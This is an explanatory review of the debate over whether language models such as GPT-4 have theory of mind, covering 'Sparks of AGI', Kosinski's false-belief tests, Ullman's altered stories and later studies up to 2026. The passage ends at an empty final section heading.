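# Theory of mind in "Sparks of AGI" and the dispute over whether language models reason about mental states

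## What did "Sparks of AGI" claim about GPT-4 and other minds?

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" is a 155-page paper on GPT-4, a large language model from the company OpenAI. Such a model is a neural network that learns patterns from vast amounts of text and then generates new text. Researchers at Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, published the paper in March 2023. Sébastien Bubeck, the lead author, and his colleagues argued that GPT-4 was a step toward artificial general intelligence (AGI). A New York Times report reprinted by Khaleej Times explains AGI as a machine that can do anything the human brain can do. Most of the examples in the Times report came from mathematics, programming and writing, but the paper also made a claim about the ability to work out what others think, which psychologists had studied for decades in children and apes.

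### Theory of mind and how psychologists test it

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, knowledge and other mental states to others and use them to predict behaviour. Adults do this routinely and without effort. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a woman searching through her purse. An onlooker assumes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and that she thinks it is in the purse. Even if the phone is on the kitchen table, she will keep searching the purse because she believes it is there.

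Research on the subject took off after 1978, when David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked in a famous article whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. Psychologists soon asked the same about children. If a girl correctly believes her toy is in the drawer, a child who predicts that she will look there may understand her belief, or may simply know where the toy is. A test can distinguish these explanations only if the girl is wrong. Psychologists therefore developed the false-belief test, which uses a story in which a character believes something the listener knows to be untrue, followed by a question about what the character thinks or will do.

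One of the two standard kinds of story is the unexpected transfer task, in which someone moves an object while a character is away. The best-known version is the Sally-Anne test, which Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith introduced in 1985. As Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues retell it in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (2018), Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, Anne moves the marble to a box, and Sally comes back. When asked where Sally will look for her marble, most children under three say the box. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move the marble.

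In an unexpected contents task, a container holds something other than what its label shows. *Mental State Understanding in Children with Agenesis of the Corpus Callosum* describes the usual version, the Smarties test. An experimenter shows a child a Smarties box and asks what is in it, and the child says candies. The experimenter opens the box to reveal pencils, closes it, and asks what the child's mother, who has not seen the pencils, will think is inside. Most four-year-olds correctly answer candies, while three-year-olds usually say pencils.

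Psychologists value these stories because children's answers change so regularly. *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* mentions hundreds of replications in which three-year-olds consistently fail rather than guess. According to the Open Encyclopedia, children all over the world go from consistently wrong to consistently right, typically in the preschool years. The age at which a child makes this change is also related to their friendships, lying and ways of persuading other people.

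### What a right answer leaves open

A single right answer can be luck, because Sally's story has two containers and a child who picks one at random is right half the time. Experimenters therefore also check that the child remembers where the marble was and knows where it is now. In *Emotional understanding in Japanese children 3–6 years*, a child earned the point only by answering both the control question and the belief question correctly.

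Extra questions do not catch a solver with a fixed habit, though. Someone who always assumes that the character is mistaken will keep passing false-belief tests without reasoning about minds, and so will someone who repeats the words on the label whenever a story mentions one. The Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski (2023) describes both possibilities in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* and guards against them with a standard true-belief control, which changes the story slightly so that the character's belief is correct.

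In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". In the false-belief version, she reads the label without looking inside, so she should think the bag holds chocolate. In one control, she opens the bag first. In another, the label says "popcorn", and in a third, she believes a cousin who tells her to ignore the label. Sam should think the bag holds popcorn in all three controls, and a solver who still answers "chocolate" is guessing, has misread the story, or never needed to track her beliefs.

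Unlike a three-year-old, a language model may pass the Sally-Anne test by recalling the answer, since models learn from text and descriptions of the test are easy to find in print. *ToMBench* (2024), a set of theory-of-mind questions for language models, reports that GPT-4, when prompted with the Sally-Anne scenario, generated test samples that closely matched the original. Written stories can also give the answer away, leaving little to infer. A child who watches the scene has to notice that Sally was out of the room, but Hyunwoo Kim (2023), in *Does GPT-4 have theory of mind capabilities?*, points to stories which state outright that a character did not see the object being moved and does not know where it is.

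Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, conclude from such problems that success on one example does not reliably prove theory of mind, but that a model that fails even one task does not have it in general. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up hints from its owner.) The second claim seems too strict. *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* reports that young children pass as often as older ones when a task does not require them to set aside what they know, so a failure can come from some other demand in the test. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, recommend the slower approach used in research on children and animals, which is to rule out rival explanations one at a time and gather converging evidence.

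### The claim and the evidence for it

When "Sparks" appeared, the argument over theory of mind in language models was already several weeks old. Kosinski posted the first version of his preprint, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, on 4 February 2023, reporting that GPT-3.5 (OpenAI's text-davinci-003, from November 2022) solved most of the preprint's false-belief tests. Ullman (2023) replied the same month, in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, that small changes to the stories turned the model's right answers into wrong ones. In March, OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft published "Sparks", and Kosinski added GPT-4 to a revision of his preprint. By 5 April, Gilson (2023) had discussed the two papers together in *Are A.I. Text Generators Thinking Like Humans*.

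The Microsoft researchers went further than Kosinski, whose title has a "may" in it. Using tests inspired by the classic ones, they concluded that GPT-4 has "a very advanced theory of mind", as Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, quote them. (Gilson and Shapira and colleagues both give the phrase as "a very advanced level of theory of mind".)

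The evidence behind that phrase was thin. Shapira and colleagues count ten examples, compared with forty in Kosinski's study, and call them anecdotal. Ten good answers show that GPT-4 could reply well, but not how often it would do so on stories that someone else had chosen.

Adapting the classic stories was a sensible precaution against rote recall, but only a partial one, because a model that has learned the pattern from one story could answer a similar one without having seen it. Shapira and colleagues compare two unexpected contents stories, one about a bottle of beer labeled "wine" and one about a hard drive of audio files labeled "video files". The two match almost phrase for phrase in grammar and meaning.

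Neither Shapira and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues mention true-belief controls when they describe the tests in "Sparks of AGI," and ten examples would leave little room for them. By comparison, a single task in the later version of Kosinski's study uses eight stories and sixteen prompts.

Judging a model's free-form answers by eye can also give the model too much credit. Shapira and colleagues point out that newer models tend to hedge, giving a rationale for each of several possible answers without committing to any. A reader who knows the right answer finds it among them and gives the model credit. They recommend automatic scoring over large sets of questions, which gives less credit for such answers.

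The paper's best-publicised puzzle concerns objects, not minds, but it shows how much the choice of example can matter. The researchers asked GPT-4 to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. They were startled when it proposed laying the eggs in rows on the book and resting the laptop on top of them. Heaven (2023), in *Large language models aren't people*, reports that Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute tried the puzzle with a toothpick, a bowl of pudding, a glass of water and a marshmallow. GPT-4 suggested balancing the full glass on the marshmallow. Both answers are anecdotes and don't establish how often GPT-4 solves such puzzles.

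Outside researchers also could not repeat the tests on the same system. "Sparks of AGI" tested an early GPT-4 that had not been fine-tuned against hate speech, misinformation and other unwanted content, and Microsoft said that the public version was less powerful. If the public GPT-4 gets a story wrong, a defender can reply that the early version would have got it right. Shapira and colleagues tested a public GPT-4 and found that it had some ability to answer theory-of-mind questions, but that this ability was not robust. Their finding is evidence against a broad claim about GPT-4, but not against a narrow claim about the version Microsoft had.

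The scientist and author Gary Marcus raised a more basic objection the day after the paper came out. OpenAI had disclosed neither GPT-4's architecture nor its training data, so nobody could check whether the test cases were new to the model. Marcus also passed on a warning from Ernest Davis, an AI researcher at New York University, that OpenAI had begun adding users' experiments to the training data. If so, a test story would stop being new to the model soon after someone tried it.

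### The reception in 2023

Marcus called the paper a press release "masquerading as science". Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the New York Times that it was an example of big companies "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches" (PYMNTS's *Microsoft’s ‘General Artificial Intelligence’ Claims Spark Debate* dates the Times report to 16 May 2023). Sap was not a neutral observer, since he had co-written both a 2022 paper that found language models lacking in theory of mind and the Clever Hans study. The most damaging criticism was his point that the Microsoft researchers themselves acknowledge in their introduction that their approach is "subjective and informal" and might not meet the standards of rigorous science.

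Ece Kamar, one of the paper's authors, also told the newspaper that GPT-4's behaviours "are not always consistent". According to Marcus, she and her co-authors acknowledged that planning on complex tasks remained unsolved. Bubeck and Peter Lee, who leads research at Microsoft, said they had been unsure how to describe the system and had chosen the phrase "Sparks of AGI" hoping to stimulate other researchers' imaginations. The phrase "a very advanced theory of mind" reflects little of this caution.

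Alison Gopnik, a Berkeley psychologist and an expert on children's cognitive development, had told the New York Times by early April that proving theory of mind in language models would take more "careful and rigorous" testing, as Gilson reports. In the May article, Gopnik also said it was not clear that the text came from anything like human reasoning or common sense, and that everybody anthropomorphizes complicated machines, including people who work in the field. Shapira and colleagues use the usual name for this tendency, the ELIZA effect, after an early chatbot, and cite "Sparks" and Kosinski's preprint as examples. The worry is especially strong here because people use their own theory of mind on GPT-4 when they conclude from its fluent remarks about a character's beliefs that it understands the character.

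Kosinski counted "Sparks" as support. The February 2024 version of his study lists it among the work of scholars who ran their own tests and found abilities like theory of mind in language models. Oddly, the list also includes the Clever Hans study and Sap's 2022 paper, which both concluded that the models lack theory of mind, or at least a robust form of it. Without those two, the list contains only "Sparks" and one other study. The Microsoft tests were independent of Kosinski's in that other people devised and ran them, but ten examples from a model that outsiders could not use add little support to his result, which rests mostly on his own forty tasks.

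## Did Kosinski's evidence hold up under stricter tests?

Kosinski's forty tasks are the main evidence for theory of mind in GPT-4, and Kosinski rewrote them during the dispute. Kosinski posted seven versions of the preprint between February 2023 and November 2024. The scores fell over those versions, but the explanation of why a language model might pass such tests hardly changed.

### Why a text predictor might learn about beliefs

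Kosinski hypothesizes that theory of mind can emerge as a by-product of training a language model to predict the next word of a text. People often write about what others believe, want and wrongly assume, so a model that kept track of these things would predict their writing better. Kosinski's example is the sentence "Virginie believes that Floriane thinks that Akasha is happy." To continue it sensibly, a model has to allow for the possibility that Virginie is wrong about Floriane, and Floriane about Akasha.

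Kosinski mentions precedents for abilities that nobody planned, such as image-processing networks that learned to count and language models that learned to translate. In people, theory of mind correlates with language ability, and those who grow up with little exposure to language develop theory of mind late. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* describes a related theory that hearing mental-state verbs and complex syntax helps children learn to reason about minds. Other researchers think this ability is an innate adaptation.

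All this makes the hypothesis plausible, but children also spend years watching and dealing with people, so we can't tell from their development how much a learner could pick up from text alone. A model might also learn to predict text using something simpler than theory of mind, such as a sense of how stories about mistaken people usually continue.

### One story, two questions

Kosinski illustrates the method with a story about Sam, who finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". The story uses "popcorn" and "chocolate" equally often, so a model can't find the answer by counting words. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 had to complete two sentences about the story. In one, Sam looks inside the bag and "can clearly see that it is full of" something, which checks whether the model has followed the story. In the other, Sam phones a friend to say she has just found a bag full of something, which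 tests the model's prediction about her belief. Only the first word of each reply is scored, so a model gets no credit for listing several possibilities.

Kosinski had GPT-4 finish each sentence 1,000 times at a setting that lets its answers vary. It always completed the sentence about the bag's contents with "popcorn" and the sentence about Sam's phone call with "chocolate". When Kosinski swapped the contents and the label, GPT-4 swapped its answers too.

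The true-belief controls went almost as well. Sam reported popcorn in 99.7% of GPT-4's completions when the label was correct and in 99.6% when her cousin had told her what was inside. GPT-4 did worst when Sam had opened the bag herself, with 88.5% for popcorn and 11.5% for chocolate. This is strange because a person would probably find that version the easiest. The official scores don't show this variation because Kosinski used the setting that makes a model's answers as repeatable as possible.

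Kosinski also fed GPT-4 the story one sentence at a time. Before the story began, the model usually guessed that Sam had found a bag of money. After the first sentence, which says that the bag is full of popcorn, it predicted 98.8% of the time that she would report popcorn. Its prediction shifted toward chocolate when the story mentioned the label, and became certain once the story said that Sam did not look inside, while its answer about the real contents stayed at popcorn. The last snack mentioned was also popcorn, so GPT-4 was not just repeating the most recent one when it predicted chocolate. This is the most suggestive evidence in the study, though Kosinski shows it for only one story of each kind.

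### How the scores changed

The March 2023 version of the preprint used forty new stories, half of them unexpected contents tasks and half unexpected transfer tasks. A research assistant had written them in August 2021 without knowing the hypothesis. To solve a task, a model had to correctly answer six questions about a story and its reversed version. Two successive GPT-3 models solved 40% and 70% of the tasks, GPT-3.5 solved 90%, and GPT-4 solved 95%. But this version of the preprint had no true-belief controls.

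Reviewers for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), which published the study in 2024, asked for changes to the stories, and Kosinski also added three controls to each. With the reversed versions, each task had eight scenarios and sixteen prompts, and a model had to answer every prompt correctly to solve the task. A model guessing between two options on each prompt would solve a task about once in 65,000 attempts.

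GPT-3.5's score fell from 90% to 60% when Kosinski corrected the stories, so a third of its apparent successes had depended on flaws in the wording. The score fell again, to 20%, after controls were added.

GPT-3.5's second drop could reflect a habit of expecting everyone to be wrong, but random errors could produce much the same fall, because the controls raised the number of prompts per task from four to sixteen. A model that got each prompt right 88% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would solve 60% of the four-prompt tasks but only 13% of the sixteen-prompt ones. Under either explanation, the model was not tracking beliefs reliably, and the 90% that attracted so much attention in early 2023 was badly inflated.

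GPT-4 held up much better, dropping from 95% to 75%. (*Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* gives scores of 90% for GPT-4 and 35% for GPT-3.5, which probably come from an intermediate revision.) Kosinski takes the smaller drop as a sign of robustness, which seems fair because a model with a fixed habit would have failed nearly every task. The 75% is an average, though. GPT-4 solved 90% of the contents tasks but only 60% of the transfer tasks, the kind that includes the Sally-Anne test.

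Kosinski argues that both kinds of task draw on a single ability, because the eleven models' scores on the two have a correlation of 0.98. This is weak evidence, since many of the models solved nothing and the newest did best on both kinds, as they would on almost any pair of language tests.

The published study's best-known claim is that GPT-4 matched six-year-old children. The figure for children comes from a 2001 meta-analysis of 178 earlier studies, whose participants never saw Kosinski's stories and, as Kosinski points out, were scored more leniently. Kosinski also cites research on the mistakes that four- to six-year-olds make in true-belief stories, so six-year-olds might well score below 75% on the full set of sixteen prompts. But children have to sit through a story and set aside what they know about the object's location, which may not be hard for a model. The comparison gives a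 rough sense of scale for one kind of test, but it doesn't establish a mental age for GPT-4.

Kosinski's wording became more careful as the scores fell. By February 2024, the title no longer included the claim about spontaneous emergence. The preprint's abstract suggests that theory of mind may have emerged, while the abstract Kosinski published in PNAS uses the phrase "ToM-like ability".

### Memorisation, surface cues and simpler explanations

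The obvious objection is that the models had already seen the answers. Kosinski replies that the stories were new and that the models' training data dated from before September 2021. He argues that even a model that remembered similar stories would need something like theory of mind to adapt the remembered answers to the controls and reversed versions. He adds that exposure to stories about mistaken people is part of his hypothesis and doesn't weaken it, since children seem to learn from such stories too.

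The first part of this reply deals well with word-for-word recall, but the evidence does not fully support the second part, because a model might need only a few general rules to adapt its answers. One such rule is that a character who looks inside a container will name what is in it. The controls cannot settle whether a large enough set of these rules would amount to theory of mind.

Kosinski again relies on the controls to answer the charge that models exploit surface cues. GPT-4 also mentioned mental states unprompted, for example by writing that Sam was surprised to find popcorn. But Kosinski concedes that recall, chance and unknown language patterns probably explain some of the correct answers. He dismisses Ullman's counterexamples mainly because there are too few to show how often a model fails.

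Pang and colleagues argued in a letter to PNAS in July 2025 that simpler explanations remain. They start from Morgan's Canon, a rule in animal research that recommends explaining behaviour by "lower" mental faculties where possible, though they accept that the rule may lack justification. Their main alternative is associative learning. The people who write the training text and those who rate a model's answers during later training have a theory of mind. A model could reproduce the patterns these people leave without having a theory of mind itself.

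They also think developers probably trained or engineered the newer models specifically to solve these tasks, because performance jumped so suddenly. They offer no direct evidence for this. GPT-4 could have improved for other reasons, and OpenAI's secrecy about its training makes the suggestion hard to check.

The tests that Pang and colleagues propose are more useful. One is to write tasks that differ from the published ones in their whole pattern, not just in names and objects. This would be a real improvement on Kosinski's battery. Another is to see whether an older model improves greatly from training alone, which would suggest that patterns in the data account for success. This test would not decide between the two sides, because Kosinski also hypothesizes that the ability comes from the data. Pang and colleagues claim only that it is premature to credit language models with theory of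 mind, not that the models lack it. Kosinski does not appear to have published a reply.

### Broader comparisons with people

False-belief tests cover a small part of theory of mind. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) added tests of irony, hints, faux pas and "strange stories", which involve situations such as misdirection. In 2023 they ran GPT-4, ChatGPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B through each test fifteen times. They also tested 1,907 people across the whole study, 250 of them on the main battery.

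Both people and models scored close to perfect on false belief, including on newly written stories. GPT-4 beat people on irony, hints and strange stories but did clearly worse on faux pas. In one faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. GPT-4 identified the remark as hurtful, but when asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it replied that this information was not in the story.

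Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations: GPT-4 could not work out what Lisa knew, it could not choose between the possibilities, or it found one more likely but would not commit to it. They therefore asked instead whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or did not know, and GPT-4 got every story right. They suggest that OpenAI's efforts to stop the model from making things up had also made it overcautious.

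LLaMA2-70B beat people on the original faux pas test, in which the speaker never knows the fact that makes the remark hurtful. In a follow-up with 900 people, some stories implied that the speaker did know. LLaMA2-70B answered these much as it answered neutral ones, while GPT-4 told the versions apart. LLaMA2-70B's high score on the original test had probably come from a tendency to answer that the speaker didn't know, whatever the story implied.

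In another follow-up, Strachan and colleagues gave 757 people altered false-belief stories, including some with transparent containers. The GPT models did poorly, as in earlier studies, but people also failed half of the alterations. Pang and colleagues would take it as a sign of explicit training if a model wrongly inferred a false belief from a story with a transparent container. That inference is weaker if people with no such training make mistakes on the same kind of story.

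The models behind these results are now outdated, and GPT-4 has since done well on harder questions. Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, found that it performed at adult level on nested questions about what one person thinks another believes a third knows.

In August 2026, *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues) replaced stories with strategy games, played by 251 people and 2,099 model agents (separate runs of a few models). Players in these games have to use their guesses about an opponent, whereas story tests only require them to state a guess about a character.

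In the first game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. Players took the role of the employee for 150 rounds against a program that adapted to them. People earned an average of 0.545 per round and GPT-5 earned 0.533, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4.1 shirked almost every time and earned only 0.371. When the researchers had it predict the employer's move before choosing, its average rose to 0.556, level with people. As on the faux pas test, changing the prompt turned a poor score into a good one.

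The second game was rock-paper-scissors, with the moves renamed J, Q and Z for the models so they could not rely on familiar words. The opponents were programs at three levels of reasoning, and those at the highest level anticipated how a player would react to them. GPT-5 outscored people against every level. People's average score fell by 0.032 with each increase in the opponent's level, while GPT-5's rose by 0.057.

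However, the language models saw a record of the last ten rounds, which people did not, and had no time limit, while people had three or four seconds to choose. Sohail and colleagues also fitted mathematical models of reasoning to the players' choices. In the employee game, the model that best fitted both people and GPT-5 assumed that players take into account how their own moves affect the opponent. Simulations from this model came close to how often people switched between working and shirking (48% simulated, 46% actual) but not how often GPT-5 did (43% simulated, 53% actual). GPT-5 can clearly predict an adaptive opponent better than people can under these conditions, but the poorer fit leaves open whether it does so in the same way.

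## Do small changes to the stories still defeat the models?

In February 2023, Ullman tested GPT-3.5 on material much closer than strategy games to the stories that began the dispute. He took two stories that the model had solved in Kosinski's tests and changed details so that the character should no longer be mistaken. If GPT-3.5 was working out what people believe, its answers should have changed with the details, but they mostly stayed the same.

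### Eight altered stories

Ullman used unfinished sentences, as Kosinski had, and recorded the probability of each possible next word. Four of the altered stories are about Sam and her bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". One unfinished sentence stops just before naming what she believes is in the bag. The other says that she is delighted with her find and stops before naming what she loves eating. In the original story Sam can't see inside the bag, so "chocolate" is the right word for both, and GPT-3.5 had given it probabilities of 99% and 82%.

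The other four are about a cat. John puts it in a basket and goes to school, Mark moves it to a box, and John comes back. The model has to complete sentences about where John thinks the cat is and where he will look for it. GPT-3.5 had correctly completed both with "basket", with a probability of 98%.

The table shows the probability that GPT-3.5 gave to the wrong answer after each change.

| Change to the story | Right answer | Wrong answer, "believes" or "thinks" | Wrong answer, "loves eating" or "will look" |
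|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | Not chocolate | 98% | 78% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her the bag holds popcorn | Popcorn | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | Box | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them, and John looks around | Box | 97% | 74% |
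| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | Box | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Box | 99% | 54% |

The exception is the second sentence about the transparent bag, where "popcorn" was GPT-3.5's likelier answer, by 58% to 36%. An earlier version of the paper had reported an error here too. Ullman traced the discrepancy to a double space before one sentence of the original prompt. The extra space made "chocolate" the likelier answer again, at 53%. The correction removes one failure from the list, but an answer that depends on a stray space is little evidence of steady reasoning about Sam.

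GPT-3.5 still failed the story with transparent containers when John was described as looking carefully around the room. It also failed when the containers were opaque but the cat's tail was sticking out of the box.

Some of the stories are less clear than they look, though. All four cat stories keep a sentence from the original saying that John (or, in the last one, John and Mark) doesn't know what happened in the room while he was away. This is hard to reconcile with a phone call in which Mark has just told him, and it could suggest that Mark has forgotten what he did. The stories about Sam don't have this problem. She has just filled the bag and wrote the false label herself, so it is hard to blame the wording when a model expects her to believe the label.

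### One failure against many successes

Ullman argues that these failures shouldn't simply be averaged with Kosinski's long list of successes. Suppose that a machine correctly answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 but fails on 213 × 261. Its average is over 99%, but it has probably memorised the easy answers rather than learned to multiply, because a general method would work on larger numbers too. Similarly, someone who understands why a label misleads Sam when the bag is opaque should see why it can't when the bag is transparent.

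This argument works only if the harder case requires nothing besides the ability in question. Many people who can multiply would get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads because they lose track of the digits. Ullman's argument depends on the changes being trivial, but people failed half of the similar changes that Strachan and colleagues tried. Strachan and colleagues add that they can't tell whether people and models were following a familiar script or had overlooked a physical fact such as transparency.

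Kosinski replies that eight stories based on two of the forty tasks are anecdotes, which can't prove that a model fails every task or show how often it fails. He is right about frequency, but his reply only partly addresses Ullman's point. Ullman accepts that GPT-3.5 solved the original stories and asks what kind of process produced the answers. A well-chosen failure can help answer that question even if such failures are rare. They were not rare for GPT-3.5, which solved only a fifth of Kosinski's tasks once they included true-belief controls.

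Kosinski also argues that failures can have irrelevant causes, just as successes can. Underprivileged children failed an item on an intelligence test because they did not know what a regatta was. Similarly, GPT-3.5 might have failed with transparent containers because it did not understand transparency. This could explain failures on two of the eight stories, but not on the others.

Kosinski credits critics, including Ullman, with helping to improve the study, and the revised tests cover some of the changes. In one control a cousin tells Sam what is in the bag, and in a second Mark phones John about the cat, much as in Ullman's stories about trusted information. In another, Sam opens the bag. She learns what she would have learned from a transparent bag, but the model doesn't have to infer that she has seen the contents. None of the controls includes a transparent container, a character who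 can't read or who wrote the label, an object on top of a container, or a question about the person who moved the object.

Even the control about the cousin is probably easier than the matching story. Ullman noticed that GPT-3.5 was much more likely to answer according to the label when Sam read it at the end. In Ullman's story, the friend speaks first and Sam reads the label last, while in Kosinski's control, the cousin calls after Sam has read the label. A model that gives too much weight to the latest information would fail Ullman's story and pass Kosinski's control. This might also explain why GPT-4 did worst on the control in which Sam opens the bag, because she reads the misleading label last in that story too.

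Ullman tested only GPT-3.5, so the paper does not directly refute claims about GPT-4, including the one in "Sparks of AGI". GPT-3.5 was the best model in the first version of Kosinski's paper, and Ullman reasonably expected weaker models to fail wherever it failed. That reasoning does not extend to stronger models, and Ullman accepted that a later one might pass. The evidence against GPT-4 came from other researchers. Shapira and colleagues applied Ullman's changes more systematically, and GPT-4 chose the right answer only 18.8% of the time when the container was transparent, according to *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2024).

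### Finding the step that fails

Pi and colleagues wanted to know why GPT-4 did so badly. Their method, SCALPEL, adds small details to a story that a model gets wrong. Each detail states something the model may have failed to infer. If adding it helps, the model was probably missing that inference.

Pi and colleagues used fourteen stories with transparent containers. In one, Anna finds a container of ice cream labeled "jam" and is delighted. The model had to choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam, so guessing would be right half the time. They gave each version of each story twenty times to ChatGPT-3.5-turbo and to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which Kosinski had also tested.

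| Change to the transparent-container story | GPT-4 correct | ChatGPT-3.5-turbo correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4% | 22.1% |
| "See-through" replaces "transparent" | 20.0% | 18.6% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20.4% | 18.9% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 40.4% | 37.1% |
| Anna looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 36.1% | 32.9% |
| Anna reads, looks, and recognizes what is inside | 89.6% | 54.3% |
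| Anna reads, looks, and recognizes what the container says | 27.1% | Not tested |
| Anna reads, looks, and visualizes what is inside | 55.7% | Not tested |

Both models did far worse than chance on the unchanged stories, so they were following the label rather than guessing. Explaining transparency made no difference, which counts against Kosinski's suggestion that models fail because they don't understand the concept, although Pi and colleagues don't rule it out entirely. When the story said that Anna looked at the container, GPT-4's score about doubled but was still below chance. GPT-4 got most answers right only when the story also said that she recognized the contents.

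Pi and colleagues added the last two versions after seeing these results. An extra sentence might have helped only because it put more words between the label and the question, or because it mentioned Anna's state of mind. The version in which she recognizes what the container says is just as long as the successful one, but GPT-4 scored only 27.1% on it. The version with "visualizes" is harder to interpret, because someone who has just read "jam" might visualize jam.

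Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was doing more than matching patterns, because their additions did not make the stories any more like Kosinski's originals. They also conclude that any theory of mind it had was less robust than a person's. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, judge the models more favorably, attributing many of the errors to limited knowledge of the world rather than a failure to represent beliefs, since a system that learns only from language has never seen a transparent bag.

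The scores don't fit that reading very well. The sentence saying that anyone can see inside supplied the missing physical fact but did not help at all. GPT-4 seems to have missed the step from looking at something to knowing what it is, which is itself part of theory of mind. Its score of almost 90% is also less impressive than it looks, because a story which says that Anna recognizes the contents has already stated what she knows. GPT-4 only had to connect this with her delight.

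Not every model of that generation failed. According to *a tom test popcorn or chocolate*, an informal post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus correctly completed Ullman's sentence about what Sam believes is in the transparent bag, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.5 answered "chocolate". But one prompt is a very small test, and Claude could have seen it in its training data.

Ullman foresaw this problem and chose not to publish a large set of altered stories, because a model trained on such a set could learn to handle more and more cases without learning to reason about minds. Ullman apologises in a footnote because even the eight published stories might have this effect.

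### New stories for reasoning models

To get around the problem, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote a new story for each of Ullman's eight changes. They tested four reasoning models: GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. They also ran Claude with its reasoning switched off. A model got full marks for a right answer with sound reasoning, and half marks if it came close or corrected itself when they asked it to explain its answer.

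The results cover two questions on each of seven stories and omit the story about the person who moved the object. The reasoning models did well on five of the seven, where 34 of their 40 scores were full marks. GPT-5 got the only zero, on a question about which way a driver who can't read will turn at a road sign. Claude got full marks on all ten questions about these five stories with reasoning on, but on only four with it off.

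In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoebox and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake would believe the box held Nike shoes, because the label would override his memory. When de Haan and colleagues asked why, Claude reversed itself and pointed out that Jake had just packed the toys. They think reasoning helps models reliably find answers already within their reach and does not give them a new ability. Claude's reversal fits this account, though a bare "Why?" can also be a hint that the answer was wrong.

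De Haan and colleagues extend the idea to Ullman's results, suggesting that GPT-3.5 largely had the skill but odd prompts disrupted it. This is more speculative because they did not test that model.

All the models struggled with the other two stories, in which the moved object is in plain view. In one, Lin moves a flower from a transparent bag of water to an aquarium while Adu is at school. In the other, Lin moves it from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase. Of the 20 scores, 18 were zero, and the other two were half marks that GPT-5 earned on the aquarium story. In the chest story, Claude's reasoning summary calls the problem "a classic false belief task" and concludes that Adu will look on the chest.

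De Haan and colleagues suggest that these two changes aren't trivial, because people solve them by picturing the room. The wording of the stories may be a simpler explanation. Neither story says that Adu looks around when he comes back, whereas Ullman's story about the cat on the basket says that John does. Both also keep the sentence saying that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, which Claude treated as the key point.

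Most people would probably assume that Adu notices a flower on top of a suitcase. But a literal reader could defend the answer "chest", especially when the question is where he will look, since he might go there before glancing around the room. Adding to the story that he looks around would help settle this. A similar addition roughly doubled GPT-4's score in the SCALPEL study, but GPT-3.5 still failed when Ullman tried one.

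The samples are also very small. De Haan and colleagues wrote only one story for each change and do not say how many times each model answered it. Their results show that models can now handle most of the kinds of change that defeated GPT-3.5, but not how often the models would succeed across many stories.

They also reprint results from a larger test, ParaphrasedToMi, a reworded set of questions in the style of the Sally-Anne test. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview answered all the false-belief questions correctly but only 36% of the true-belief ones. o3-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model, scored 99.5% on false-belief questions and 28.5% on true-belief ones at its highest effort setting. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, showed the opposite pattern, with 38.5% and 80.5%. o1-preview and o3-mini seem to have answered as if characters would be mistaken, a habit that true-belief controls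 are meant to catch. DeepSeek R1 was more balanced, at 77% and 59.5%. These results don't include GPT-5.

GPT-5 has done very well on at least one ordinary false-belief story. A study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested it for the curse of knowledge, the tendency to let what you know affect your estimate of what someone else believes. Adults show this bias, but GPT-5 consistently assigned a probability of about 100% to the container where the character would expect to find the object. However, a model that always predicts a false belief would get the same score, so this result is no substitute for a test that uses altered stories.

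Nobody appears to have published a test of Ullman's changes on models released later in 2026. Recent papers still describe the failures in the present tense, but some of the evidence is old. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) calls breakdown under small changes a common finding, relying on Ullman and on Shapira and colleagues, who tested models from 2023 or earlier. Other researchers have begun to use the failures to design better tests. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (July 2026) uses stories written so that a model cannot succeed just by copying words, favouring the most recent information or recognizing a familiar template.

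## What would success show about belief tracking and general intelligence?

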